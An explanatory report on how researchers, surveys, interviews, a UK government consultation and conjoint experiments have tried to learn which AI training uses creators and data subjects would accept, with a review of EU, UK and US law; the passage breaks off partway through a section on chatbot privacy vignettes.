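# Asking creators and data subjects which AI uses of their data they would accept

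## What contributors are asked to permit

Developers train generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, on very large collections of text, pictures, music, computer code and records of what people say and do. Millions of people made that material or appear in it, and most were never asked for permission. Researchers have since tried to learn what terms these people would have accepted, using interviews, surveys, offers of real money, observation of how people respond to the settings and contracts they are given, and small groups of citizens who meet to discuss the question.

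Here, a data contributor is anyone whose work or personal information ends up in training data. The term covers novelists, illustrators, session drummers and programmers who publish code, as well as patients whose scans are stored in hospital archives and anyone who types a question to a chatbot.

### Authors, owners and the people described

A memoir can involve three parties with different claims. The woman who wrote it is its creator, and her claim rests on having made it. Her publisher may own the copyright and so decide who can copy the text, which makes the publisher the rights holder. Her former husband, who appears in the book, is a data subject, the person whom a piece of personal data is about, and his claim rests on privacy. A developer who has only the publisher's permission does not know whether the writer or her former husband would accept the use.

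Permission is harder to arrange for music. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that a single track can involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer, sound engineers and another musician whose recording the track samples. The composition (melody and lyrics) and the recording also have separate copyrights, which record labels and music publishers often manage on the musicians' behalf.

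Many creators gave up ownership of their work long before AI was involved. A software engineer interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) saw no need for anyone to ask her permission, because her employer pays for the code and "they own it". Payment also tends to go to the owners. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) covers 24 major deals in which AI companies bought data, and only seven of them paid the original creators. News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and the researchers who publish with Wiley received nothing from the deals for their work.

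Copyright does not cover some of what creators most want to control. It has traditionally allowed people to imitate an artist's style as long as they copy no substantial part of a particular work, and it does not protect a person's face or voice. Some countries protect likeness through other laws, such as the American right of publicity, which bars commercial use of a person's likeness without permission.

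Chatbot users are both creators and data subjects. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an implicit exchange in which the company offers a free or subsidised service and its terms of service give it the right to train on the conversations. A user who asks for advice about her sister's illness has accepted those terms, at least formally, but her sister has not.

### How data enters a model

Developers first collect the data, mostly with crawlers, programs that visit web pages one after another and copy them. They add archives that they license, files that users upload and, in some cases, their own customers' conversations. Conditions set at this stage control access to the data. A publisher can sign a contract, and a hospital can release scans only to researchers who apply. A website can carry a consent signal, a machine-readable statement of permission or refusal, such as a line in the robots.txt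 file that identifies pages crawlers should not visit.

Next the developer trains the model. A language model receives the text in small pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and predicts each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct pieces more likely, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model retains some passages almost word for word, but most works leave only a faint influence spread over billions of weights, and nobody can delete one essay from the model the way they could delete a file from a folder.

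A contributor can attach terms to training that specify which company may train, which model, and for what purpose. Hutiri and colleagues doubt that such terms achieve much. They argue that permission to train is in practice a yes or a no, and that it gives the rights holder no direct means to control how, where or for how long the model runs. The developer can also train later models on synthetic data produced by the first model, and then no longer needs the original data. On this account, a contributor who sets conditions on later use has to trust the developer to keep them.

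In deployment, people outside the training team start to use the model. Hutiri and colleagues split this stage into inference, when a user sends a request and the model produces an output, and dissemination, when the user shares the output. Contributors could set conditions on both. A singer might allow requests that name her but forbid posting the results on certain platforms. Contributors could also be paid at every stage, through a fee for training, a smaller sum each time a request draws on their work, and a share of what the output earns. These terms are harder to apply when a request names nobody. If a user asks for a picture in anime style, there is no single rights holder to consult.

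### The conditions that recur

The best-known list is consent, credit and compensation. Kyi and colleagues trace the phrase to Monica Boţa-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples, and creative workers took it up when generative AI arrived. Consent here means the worker agrees freely and with adequate information. Credit means the developer acknowledges the worker's contribution, and compensation means a return, in money or otherwise. No regulator has adopted the trio as a rule, and it is not a technical standard.

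Four more conditions come up again and again, and an example of each of the seven shows how different they are in kind.

- Consent. One engineer in the interviews wanted notice of any training on his code in a form that "gives me time to react".
- Credit. Some interviewees wanted their names attached to a model's training data. A novelist preferred anonymity, on the ground that nobody would know who she was. Most countries give authors a moral right to recognition as the source of their work, while United States copyright law has no enforceable equivalent.
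- Compensation. HarperCollins, the book publisher, licensed titles for AI training at 5,000 dollars each and split the money evenly with the authors.
- Purpose. The musician Grimes lets people use an AI version of her voice on their own original recordings. In the reading that Hutiri and colleagues give of her terms, a user may not put that voice on somebody else's copyrighted song.
- Kind of user. A product designer told Kyi and colleagues that he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model that had learned from his work.
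- Duration. News Corp's licence to OpenAI, worth more than 250 million dollars, runs for five years.
- Withdrawal. A programmer was fairly relaxed about training on his code while the tools remained weak, and said he would become "a lot more reluctant" once they could threaten his job.

Permissions that are recorded only once can become outdated. The programmer's answer depended on what the technology could do at the time, and the technology has changed a great deal since. Conditions also differ in when they apply. A developer can settle payment before training starts, but terms about purpose, users, duration and withdrawal apply afterwards, when the contributor has the least control.

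### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the most influential account of why someone might reasonably object to a machine processing a photograph they put on a public website. She set it out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. On this view, privacy is not the same as secrecy, or as each person's control over every fact about themselves.

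Helen Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Transmission principles include confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and consent. If a patient tells a doctor about their depression, the doctor can appropriately share this with a specialist to arrange treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer instead, only the recipient has changed, but the flow is now a serious breach.

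The scheme fits the conditions above fairly well. The kind of user concerns the recipient, while payment, purpose, duration and withdrawal are all terms of transmission. The scheme also explains why "it was already public" does not settle the argument. Posting a drawing for other illustrators to see is one flow, and using it to train a commercial image generator is a different flow, with a new recipient and new terms.

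Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, has limits as a guide here. The norms of medicine or friendship took a long time to form, and model training has no settled norms yet. Nissenbaum also allows that a new practice can be better than the custom it disturbs if it serves the aims of the setting better, so a breach of custom is a reason to examine the practice but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Norms also differ from individual permission, since a person may agree to a flow that violates the norms or refuse one that everybody else finds ordinary. Asking people what they would accept yields evidence about both the norms and individual permission.

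### The law in late 2026

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Developers don't need rights holders' consent beforehand, but under Article 4(3) rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving this use, for example by machine-readable means for online content. Article 3 separately allows research organisations to mine works even when rights holders have reserved this use. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with reservations made under Article 4(3).

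In practice, the rules for reserving rights under Article 4 are unsettled. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national versions. Germany recognises a reservation for online works only in machine-readable form, Poland also asks for metadata, and the Slovak text prescribes no form. The European Commission consulted on acceptable technical protocols from December 2025, but by October 2026 it had published no list. Two court cases were also open then. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves reproduction, and whether Article 4 applies to it. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer's suit against the maker of an image dataset, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had scheduled a hearing for September 2026 and had not yet decided. The appeal court in Hamburg had earlier let the photographer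 rely on a reservation made by an image agency, so an intermediary's signal can count as the creator's own.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives data subjects a separate route, since it applies to personal data regardless of who owns the text or picture that contains them. But Kyi and colleagues note that consent is only one of its six lawful bases for processing personal data. A company may instead rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own, and then it need not ask first, though the person may object. If the company relies on consent, the person must give it freely, for a specific use and with adequate information, and can withdraw it at any time. The regulation is stricter about health data and forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research under safeguards.

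In the United States, the question is whether training counts as fair use, a defence that excuses copying without permission. Of the four factors judges weigh, two have mattered most in the AI cases. One is the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it makes something new of the work. The other is the effect on the market for the original.

On 29 September 2026 one federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. According to Ohio State University Libraries' *fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update* (2026), the trial judge had found that Ross used the headnotes to build a competing product, and had also considered the potential market for AI training data. Authors Alliance, a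 group that favours broad fair use, objects to the ruling in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Its complaint concerns merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect a form of words when there are hardly any other ways to express the idea. The judges stressed that Ross's product found existing court opinions and generated no text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost at once.

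The rulings in those cases differ on whether training a language model is fair use. Two judges in California ruled within two days of each other in June 2025, and lecture slides by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarize the outcomes. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training was fair use but that stocking a general library with pirated books was not, and the parties settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that such training would usually fall outside fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case badly.

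The next decision is up to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked him in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that in November he admitted 56 briefs from outside groups. The companies say their models learn from works without reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

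If the companies win and the ruling survives appeal, copyright will not help American writers who refuse to let AI developers use their work. To enforce their conditions, they will have to rely on contracts or keep their work out of developers' reach. If the publishers win, developers will have to buy licences from rights holders, whose terms may differ from the writers' own.

### What people say and what they do

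What contributors say they want or would do, called their stated preference, can differ from what their choices suggest they want, called their revealed preference. For example, a chatbot user might say in a survey that she would let the company train on her conversations only if it paid her, but never open the settings page where she could turn the training off.

Economists have usually trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, because choices have real consequences for the person making them. That is reasonable, but choices about data use reflect much besides preference. A contributor may not know that the relevant setting exists. One engineer told Kyi and colleagues that staff at his company "can't really tell them they can't use our code", so his silence reflects his job more than his wishes. Even a refusal can mislead, because, as Lawenda shows, the company that hosts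 a website often sets the consent signal, and the owner may never have thought about it. Surveys, unlike observed choices, can cover uses that nobody has offered yet.

How can anyone learn what contributors would permit, when what they say conflicts with what they do and both depend on how the choice is presented? And how much weight should a developer give those preferences when it may have no legal duty to ask about them?

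## Interviews, opinion surveys and public consultations

To learn what contributors would permit, researchers have interviewed a few dozen people at length, trade bodies have sent questionnaires to thousands of authors, and the British government invited anyone with a view to write in. Almost everyone who replies wants developers to ask first and to pay, but people differ much more on particular terms. The biggest totals come from people who chose to answer, so they are harder to interpret than they look.

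### Writers on the terms they would accept

For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) held hour-long interviews with 33 novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers in the United States and Canada. They recruited them through their own contacts, cold emails, writers' forums (including some for people who write with AI) and introductions from earlier interviewees. Eleven of the 33 earned most of their income from creative writing, and eight used language models regularly. The team analysed the interviews as they came in and revised its questions five times. For example, early interviewees cared a great deal about whether a company, a charity or a university was building the model, so the team added a question about that.

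Gero and colleagues group the writers' reasoning under three principles. The creative chain is the idea that writers learn by reading, imitating and reworking each other's writing, and so should let others do the same with their books. For this reason, some interviewees felt ambivalent or even positive about AI training. Respect means recognising that a book takes time and expertise. The human element is the belief that writing passes from one person to another. Every interviewee who talked about an audience meant human readers, and several had trouble saying who the audience of a training set would be.

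These principles lead different writers to different terms. Professionals mostly wanted money, as the ordinary way to show respect for work. A romance novelist compared training to the sale of foreign rights, which a publisher has to negotiate in the contract. A poet who had made 20 dollars from poetry in their life felt ambivalent about the effect on a career, and would have been more willing to opt in if someone had explained the project's purpose. Many writers would ask less of a non-profit than of a company that could afford to pay, though professionals tended to want payment from both.

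The interviewers also described concrete cases. In one, a company trains a model on the writer's books and charges a monthly subscription, and the interviewer then replaces the company with a university laboratory or with a non-profit that gives the model away. In another, users write cover letters or poems with the model, or lawyers use it for clients who cannot pay. The interviewers offered a list of possible conditions, including a single fee, royalties, royalties only when somebody uses the model for creative writing, a public list of contributors, a ban on uses that compete with the writer, and free access to the model.

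The writers objected to many of these options. A fantasy novelist would consider agreeing if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but thought that impossible to enforce because users would lie about what they were writing. The same novelist liked the idea of credit, but concluded that nobody would read a list of 864,000 names. Individual payments might be tiny. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 600 kilobytes as plain text, and Gero and colleagues put the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at 700 gigabytes, so one novel makes up about a millionth of the total. Later models have trained on far more data. One journalist guessed that a fair price might be 23 cents and did not want a cheque for that amount. Another writer argued that grants or a tax to offset the disruption would be better than paying each author, and a third suggested something like stock options.

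Some writers disagreed for reasons other than money. Two writers from racial groups underrepresented in both publishing and model output were enthusiastic about contributing because they wanted the models to be more diverse. A Black writer and scholar feared that blending so many sources would instead produce "deracialized" art that suits people already in power. An essayist who had written throughout a gender transition trusted human readers to notice the date on an old piece, but feared that a model would drop the date and that somebody could use the words against trans people.

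Most of the 33 writers Gero and colleagues interviewed objected to how companies had trained AI on creative writing rather than to such training in principle, and they doubted that anyone could hold a company to a promise. The sample cannot show how common that view is among writers, because the researchers chose people for variety and partly from among their acquaintances. The interviews are better evidence of the conditions writers might set. They revealed several that a questionnaire written without talking to writers might have missed, such as withholding recent work until the author has earned what they can from it.

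### Why a single consent was not enough

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. They recruited them through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr, and the average age was about 29. Almost all participants wanted developers to ask them before training on their work, and all wanted compensation.

Employees often counted their salary as compensation for the company's use of their work, but only while they held the job. Many wanted something extra if the company went on using their work after they left. They also distinguished between what they made for an employer and what they made for themselves. A product designer did not much mind a model learning from his work for the company, but said he would be angry if it learned from his personal projects. A survey that asks only about "your work" will miss this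 distinction.

The interviewees wanted to know how long the company would keep their work, and they wanted time to think before answering. Most also believed that the tools could not yet replace them. One programmer would become reluctant to agree once the tools threatened his job, and he was not the only one. A freelance novelist was content for clients to train on writing they had bought from her, but she worried about the day when a model could write a novel that did not sound computer-generated.

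Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent again when the technology or working conditions change. They want companies to ask in several ways, since most people ignore notices, and to protect workers from any penalty for refusing. Where an individual cannot safely refuse, they suggest collective consent through bodies such as works councils, the elected staff committees that some European countries require.

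They limit their proposal to future models. If a worker refuses when asked a second time, the company would not have to remove the work from models it has already trained. A developer can train a new model on synthetic data from the old one, as Hutiri and colleagues pointed out, so a late refusal may achieve little. It would still stop the company from training on new work.

### Surveys of authors, artists and the public

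Surveys reach more people than interviews but ask fewer questions. The largest survey of authors comes from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, a British body that collects fees for writers when others copy their work. Of the 13,574 UK authors who took part, 91% wanted developers to ask permission, 96% wanted payment and 87% wanted credit. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 5% wanted payment without insisting on permission, and at least 9% wanted it without insisting on credit. Payment was the most popular condition, as might be expected among members and contacts of an organisation that pays authors for copying.

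The Authors Guild, a US professional association, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023. Gero and colleagues quote its conclusion that members were almost universally opposed to training on their work without permission. The Guild had sued OpenAI a few months earlier, so its members had heard one side of the case in some detail. The result also does not show how many would give permission if a developer asked.

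Visual artists seem to think much the same. Gero and colleagues cite a survey of more than 400 of them by Lovato and colleagues (2024), in which a majority thought developers should disclose their training data and worried about AI's effect on their industry. In practice, disclosure comes before any other condition, because an artist cannot ask for payment or withdraw her pictures if she does not know that a developer used them.

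MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors and received some 850 answers, a response rate of about 14%. The publisher deserves credit for reporting both figures, because many surveys give only the number of people who replied.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared the public with people who build AI. They received 336 responses during 2025 and dropped self-described academics and industry professionals who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, which left 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Participants answered on a five-point scale whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

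Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners see licensing as slow and expensive, and that their pay and careers may benefit from quick progress. If that is right, the 64% is the more informative figure, because it comes from people who could lose from the answer they gave. The group had only 76 people, and the researchers reached them largely through university mailing lists and industry contacts.

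The survey question never mentions copyright, although Loakman and Lin discuss the result as a judgment on copyrighted material and the consent of copyright holders. Its examples are social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, and it uses the term "informed consent", which comes from medical and research ethics. Some respondents were probably thinking of their own holiday photographs. Respondents also had no way to say that a clear notice and an easy opt-out would satisfy them. The question asked what companies should be able to do, and a person who thinks companies ought to ask permission may still give it.

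Loakman and Lin's respondents were also gloomier about AI than those in a better survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew found in 2024 that 17% of the US public and 56% of the experts it surveyed expected AI's long-term effect to be favourable. Loakman and Lin's figures for a similar question were 10% and 33%. They criticise Pew's survey for "a substantial response bias" because it questioned members of a standing panel, but that criticism applies more to their own survey. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, whereas Loakman and Lin posted links on Reddit and on a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Some of the gap may also arise because most of their respondents were European and the surveys were a year apart.

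All these questionnaires share a weakness unrelated to who replied. Agreeing that authors deserve permission, payment and credit had no consequences for respondents, and they never had to choose between the three. The results therefore don't distinguish an author who would happily give up credit for 500 dollars from one who would refuse at any price.

### The British consultation

The biggest exercise was a UK government consultation, held from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, on how copyright law should treat AI training. British law already requires a licence for most copying for AI training, with an exception for data mining only if it is for non-commercial research. The consultation offered four options, and the government said at the outset that it preferred option 3, which resembles the EU's rule.

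| Option | What it would do | Support among online responses | Support with emails counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% | very low |
| 3 | Allow data mining unless the rights holder opts out, with transparency rules | 3% | 3% |

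The UK government published two sets of percentages, based on different counts of responses. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations who used the online form. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the 1,410 who had sent emails, for a total of 11,520. Newspapers had already reported the higher number, and *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*, in the television trade magazine Broadcast, gave 88% as a share of all 11,500 responses.

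The emails evidently differed from the forms. If the later percentages are shares of all 11,520 responses, roughly three in ten emails favoured compulsory licensing (option 1) and about as many favoured leaving the law alone (option 0). Some stated no preference. The difference between the emails and the forms is smaller than it seems, because both options keep the rule that developers need a licence. Many supporters of option 1 told the government that they liked the existing law and wanted it enforced, above all by making developers disclose what they had trained on. Together the two options had 91% support.

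Respondents who chose option 1 may also want to sell. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it.

#### What the respondents argued

Creators objected to the opt-out partly on principle. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said that a system based on permission must obtain consent, not assume it. Others thought the opt-out would not work. Many individuals used a template answer to argue that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from models trained on their work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, said that individuals could not opt out large volumes of work. Respondents also noted that when a work has several authors, one might opt out and the others might not.

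Several AI developers opposed option 3 for the opposite reason. They expected opting out to become so easy that many rights holders would do it, and the exception would then be of little use to developers. OpenAI feared it would have to check for new reservations before every training run, then remove works and retrain. Google supported a modified version, and some technology firms called it a reasonable compromise.

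Creators predicted that few rights holders would manage to opt out, while developers predicted that too many would. The government concluded that it could not forecast which was right. The eleven thousand responses could not settle the question, because it depended on what millions of rights holders, most of whom had not responded, would do when faced with a particular form or file.

#### How the government read the result

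About 80 officials read every response, without using AI to sort them. The government warned against treating the totals as a poll, saying they partly reflected the large number of replies from individual creators and the creative industries. More than 3,000 responses copied or adapted template letters and survey answers provided by campaigners, and officials recorded each one separately. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 3 or option 2. The government also noted that the researchers, museums and libraries who replied might not reflect the full range of sectors that use AI.

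On 18 March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred approach and said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that a reform would meet its aims. It did not intervene in the licensing market, and it promised to work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data. It did not adopt option 1 either, despite 81% support. Large AI firms had told officials that they train their models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so a stricter UK rule on copying would not apply to them. Applying UK law to models trained abroad might lead some firms to withdraw their products from the country. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* gave no monetary values for the options and did not select one.

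Opposition on this scale led the government to drop its own proposal but not to adopt the alternative that respondents preferred. That seems a defensible use of a consultation. Officials learned that the people the opt-out was supposed to protect did not want it and thought they could not use it, and that many of the firms it was supposed to help did not want it either. They could learn this without knowing what share of all British creators agreed.

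The European Commission's call for evidence drew 432 responses. The British consultation received about 27 times as many, although the EU has more than six times the population. In Britain, campaigners distributed ready-made answers, and Parliament was debating copyright and AI while the consultation was open. The number of replies mostly reflects how well somebody organised them, so the gap is weak evidence that people in the EU care less about their work. A call for evidence also collects free-text comments on a planned measure, so it produces arguments rather than a headline percentage that the press can repeat.

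### What self-selection can do to a percentage

Some people answer a questionnaire and others don't, and the two groups may think differently. The MIT Press survey had a response rate of 14%, which makes it a convenient example. Suppose that 90% of those who reply to such a survey agree with some statement, for instance that developers must ask before training on their books. (The 90% is made up for the example.) Let r be the share of authors who reply, p the share of those who agree, and q the share who would agree among the authors who stayed silent. Then

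true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Authors who responded and agreed make up 0.14 × 0.90, or 12.6%, of all the authors. The survey contains no information about how many of the 86% who did not respond would agree. If none of them agree, the true share is 12.6%, and if all of them do, it is 98.6%. So the survey by itself shows only that the true share lies between about 13% and 99%.

A poll's usual margin of error does not account for the people who did not answer. For 850 answers and 90% agreement, it is about two percentage points either way, but it measures only the chance variation in a random sample. More answers at the same response rate would shrink the margin but not the gap between 13% and 99%, which depends only on the share of people who do not answer.

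Of the authors who replied, 90% agreed. The true share among all the authors would be below half only if fewer than about 43% of those who did not reply agreed. Because agreeing replies outnumber the rest by nine to one, authors who agree would have to be nine times as likely to reply as the others for the true share to be half. If they were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be 75%.

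A ninefold difference would be surprising when a publisher writes to a list of its own authors, but not in an open consultation. An illustrator who fears for her income, and whose association has sent her a letter to sign, may well be a hundred times likelier to respond than one who has never heard of the consultation. The British consultation also had no list of people invited to respond, so it has no response rate and nobody can calculate even the wide bounds above.

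The British authors, the American authors and the visual artists gave similar answers, but this agreement adds less evidence than one might hope. The surveys probably all attracted people who care strongly about AI and dislike it, so their errors would lean the same way and not cancel out.

Self-selected results can still establish a minimum. In the example, at least 765 authors want developers to ask them, and a publisher that licensed the whole catalogue without asking would override the wishes of at least that many. If each contributor decides about her own work, the majority view matters little, and a true share of 13% wanting to be asked is as good a reason to ask as one of 99%. The share matters more when somebody has to choose a default for people who will never respond, which is also when the views of the authors who did not respond matter most.

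Self-selection also doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. For example, the claim that nobody can attach an opt-out to copies of a photograph that other people have posted is right or wrong however many template letters repeat it. Answers that go against the respondent's interest, such as those of the AI practitioners who wanted a consent rule, also deserve more weight than answers that serve it.

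A publisher in this position could correct for non-response by drawing 200 names at random from the 5,150 authors who did not reply and telephoning them until nearly all had answered. This method is well known and fairly cheap, and it would give a better estimate for the authors as a whole than another 5,000 volunteers would. If 60% of those sampled agreed, the estimate for all 6,000 would be 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 60%, or about 64%, with a margin of roughly six points.

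## Conjoint surveys and other choice experiments

A conjoint survey makes people give up one condition to get another, which the surveys of authors did not do. People choose between offers whose features vary at random, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Health researchers call the same method a discrete choice experiment. A factorial vignette survey is similar, but people rate short descriptions of a situation one at a time, with details that vary at random.

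Market researchers popularized conjoint analysis (Brauner, 2026, *From Prompts to Preferences*), and health economists and political scientists now use it heavily. The experiments on creative work and personal data show that people will trade away conditions they care about, at least in a survey. Results differ on how much it matters who gets the data and why.

### From a list of conditions to a set of offers

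Researchers start by listing the conditions that might matter, called attributes, and give each a few values, called levels. Payment is an attribute, for example, and 100 dollars is one of its levels. To draw up their list for *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data*, Viberg Johansson, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) read the earlier literature, held 14 focus groups in the UK, Iceland and Sweden, asked the participants to rank what they had discussed, and listened to eight people think aloud as they worked through a draft. Brauner puts the practical limit at six attributes, because respondents tire quickly beyond that.

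Next, a computer combines the levels into offers. The number of possible offers multiplies with every attribute (five attributes with four levels each already make 1,024), so researchers usually show a random draw or let an algorithm pick a smaller set that still separates the effects of the attributes. Randomising lets researchers tell the effect of the fee from the effect of who offers it. In real licensing deals, the high fees may come mostly from large companies, so an author's acceptance doesn't show whether she liked the fee or the company. In a randomised survey, a high fee appears as often with a university as with a company.

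In the studies below, each respondent then completes between five and sixteen tasks. Some researchers make people pick one of two offers, some add a "none of these" option, and some show a single offer to accept or refuse. Respondents who must pick one of two offers cannot show that they would refuse both.

### An invented licence for a drawing

Suppose 500 illustrators each see six pairs of offers to license a drawing for AI training and choose one offer from each pair. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Each offer pays either 100 or 300 dollars, either credits the illustrator or does not, and allows either any use or only non-commercial use. A coin toss decides each of these terms. The illustrators make 3,000 choices among 6,000 offers, about half of which allow only non-commercial use.

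The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014. For non-commercial use it is

AMCE = average of [Pr(chosen | non-commercial, other features) − Pr(chosen | any use, other features)]

The average covers all respondents and all combinations of the other features, weighted by how often the survey showed each combination. Because the coin tosses are independent, subtracting one choice rate from the other gives a good estimate. If the illustrators chose 1,770 of the 3,000 non-commercial offers (59%) and 1,230 of the 3,000 others (41%), the estimated AMCE is 18 percentage points.

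An AMCE of 18 points means that the non-commercial offer wins 68% of the pairs in which the two offers differ on commercial use. In the other half of the pairs, both offers have the same rule on use, so the rule cannot affect the choice, and when both are non-commercial, one of them must win. Across all pairs, non-commercial offers therefore win 59% of the time. These figures do not mean that 18% of illustrators care about commercial use, or that 59% prefer to forbid it. With two levels and a forced choice between two offers, the AMCE is always the winning share in the pairs that differ minus 50 points, so it can never exceed 50.

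The AMCE does not convert directly into money. For that, researchers usually fit a logit model, which gives each offer a score, V, that adds up what its features are worth:

V = 0.4 × (payment in hundreds of dollars) + 0.4 × credit + 0.8 × non-commercial

Credit and non-commercial count as 1 if the offer includes them and 0 if it does not. The model assumes that a person picks the offer with the higher utility, meaning its score plus a random amount for everything the researchers did not record. If those random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the chance that someone picks offer A over offer B is

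Pr(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

A computer searches for the coefficients that make the choices people made as likely as possible, which here are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. If two offers differ only in the rule on use, their scores differ by 0.8, and the formula gives the non-commercial offer a 69% chance of being chosen. When people accept or refuse a single offer, the same model gives Pr(accept) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−V)], where V is measured relative to refusing.

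The units of V mean nothing by themselves, but their ratios do. Non-commercial use is worth 0.8 units and each 100 dollars is worth 0.4, so

value of non-commercial use = (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × 100 dollars = 200 dollars

A non-commercial licence for 100 dollars scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and an unrestricted licence for 300 dollars scores 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the illustrators would split evenly between them. On average, they would want 200 dollars more to allow commercial use. This estimate assumes that the third hundred dollars matters as much as the first, and it is not reliable for fees far above those in the survey, such as 5,000 dollars.

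### What a photographer's name is worth

For *The price of creativity* (2025), Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias ran what they believe was the first conjoint experiment on copyright, in December 2020. They recruited 718 members of the British public and 546 people in creative jobs, about half British and half American. Each participant described a landscape photo they had taken with their own phone and imagined that a guidebook publisher wanted to buy the rights. They then made six choices, each between two contracts. Each contract set a price of 25 or 50 and either allowed or did not allow the publisher to do each of four things: use the photo without naming the photographer, issue copies, reproduce it in any medium, and make a different work from it.

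Among the British public, halving the price from 50 to 25 pounds made a contract about 13 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Not being credited by name had about the same effect, so the credit was worth about 25 pounds to them. Credit mattered slightly more than price to British professionals (17 points against 13) and slightly less than price to American professionals. The three economic rights also affected choices, but less. The right to make a different work from the photo, which is the one closest to AI training, mattered more to people with degrees than to others.

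Professionals and the public gave similar answers, though professionals responded slightly more strongly to price. That is encouraging for researchers who cannot afford to recruit many professionals. But Kantorowicz and colleagues kept only 1,264 of their 2,713 participants, after removing people who failed an attention check, did not describe a photo or did not finish. Those who remained were probably more careful than the average person who signs a contract.

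The trade of a name for 25 pounds also depends on the survey's format, which doesn't let participants reject both contracts. A photographer who would never give up her name must still choose when both contracts drop it, and her choice then reflects only what she thinks of the other terms. The average can therefore look like a price for the right to be named even if many participants would not sell it. In an earlier experiment by Bechtold and Engel, which Kantorowicz and colleagues used as their benchmark, participants could decline to trade, and only 39% of the Americans and 25% of the continental Europeans were willing to give up that right.

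Conjoint evidence on creators and AI training is very thin. None of the experiments in this section offered a writer, illustrator or musician a licence to train a model, and Kantorowicz and colleagues collected their answers two years before ChatGPT appeared. A guidebook publisher who prints one photo is a poor stand-in for a developer who trains a model on it along with billions of others. Cost is a weak reason not to run such an experiment with creators, since Kantorowicz and colleagues calculated that 261 people making six choices each are enough to detect an AMCE of five points. The list of possible conditions that Gero and colleagues put to writers could supply the attributes.

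### Being told and being asked

Researchers have run larger experiments on personal data, especially health records. In these experiments, being told about the use usually affects people's acceptance more than any other condition does.

The study closest to AI training concerns chatbot logs. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, built vignettes on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information should fit the norms of its setting. Each of 300 American ChatGPT users read 30 scenarios in which somebody had shared their conversations, and rated on a scale of 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. Seven details varied:

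- the recipient (seven kinds, including a hospital, a big tech company and an insurer)
- the recipient's location
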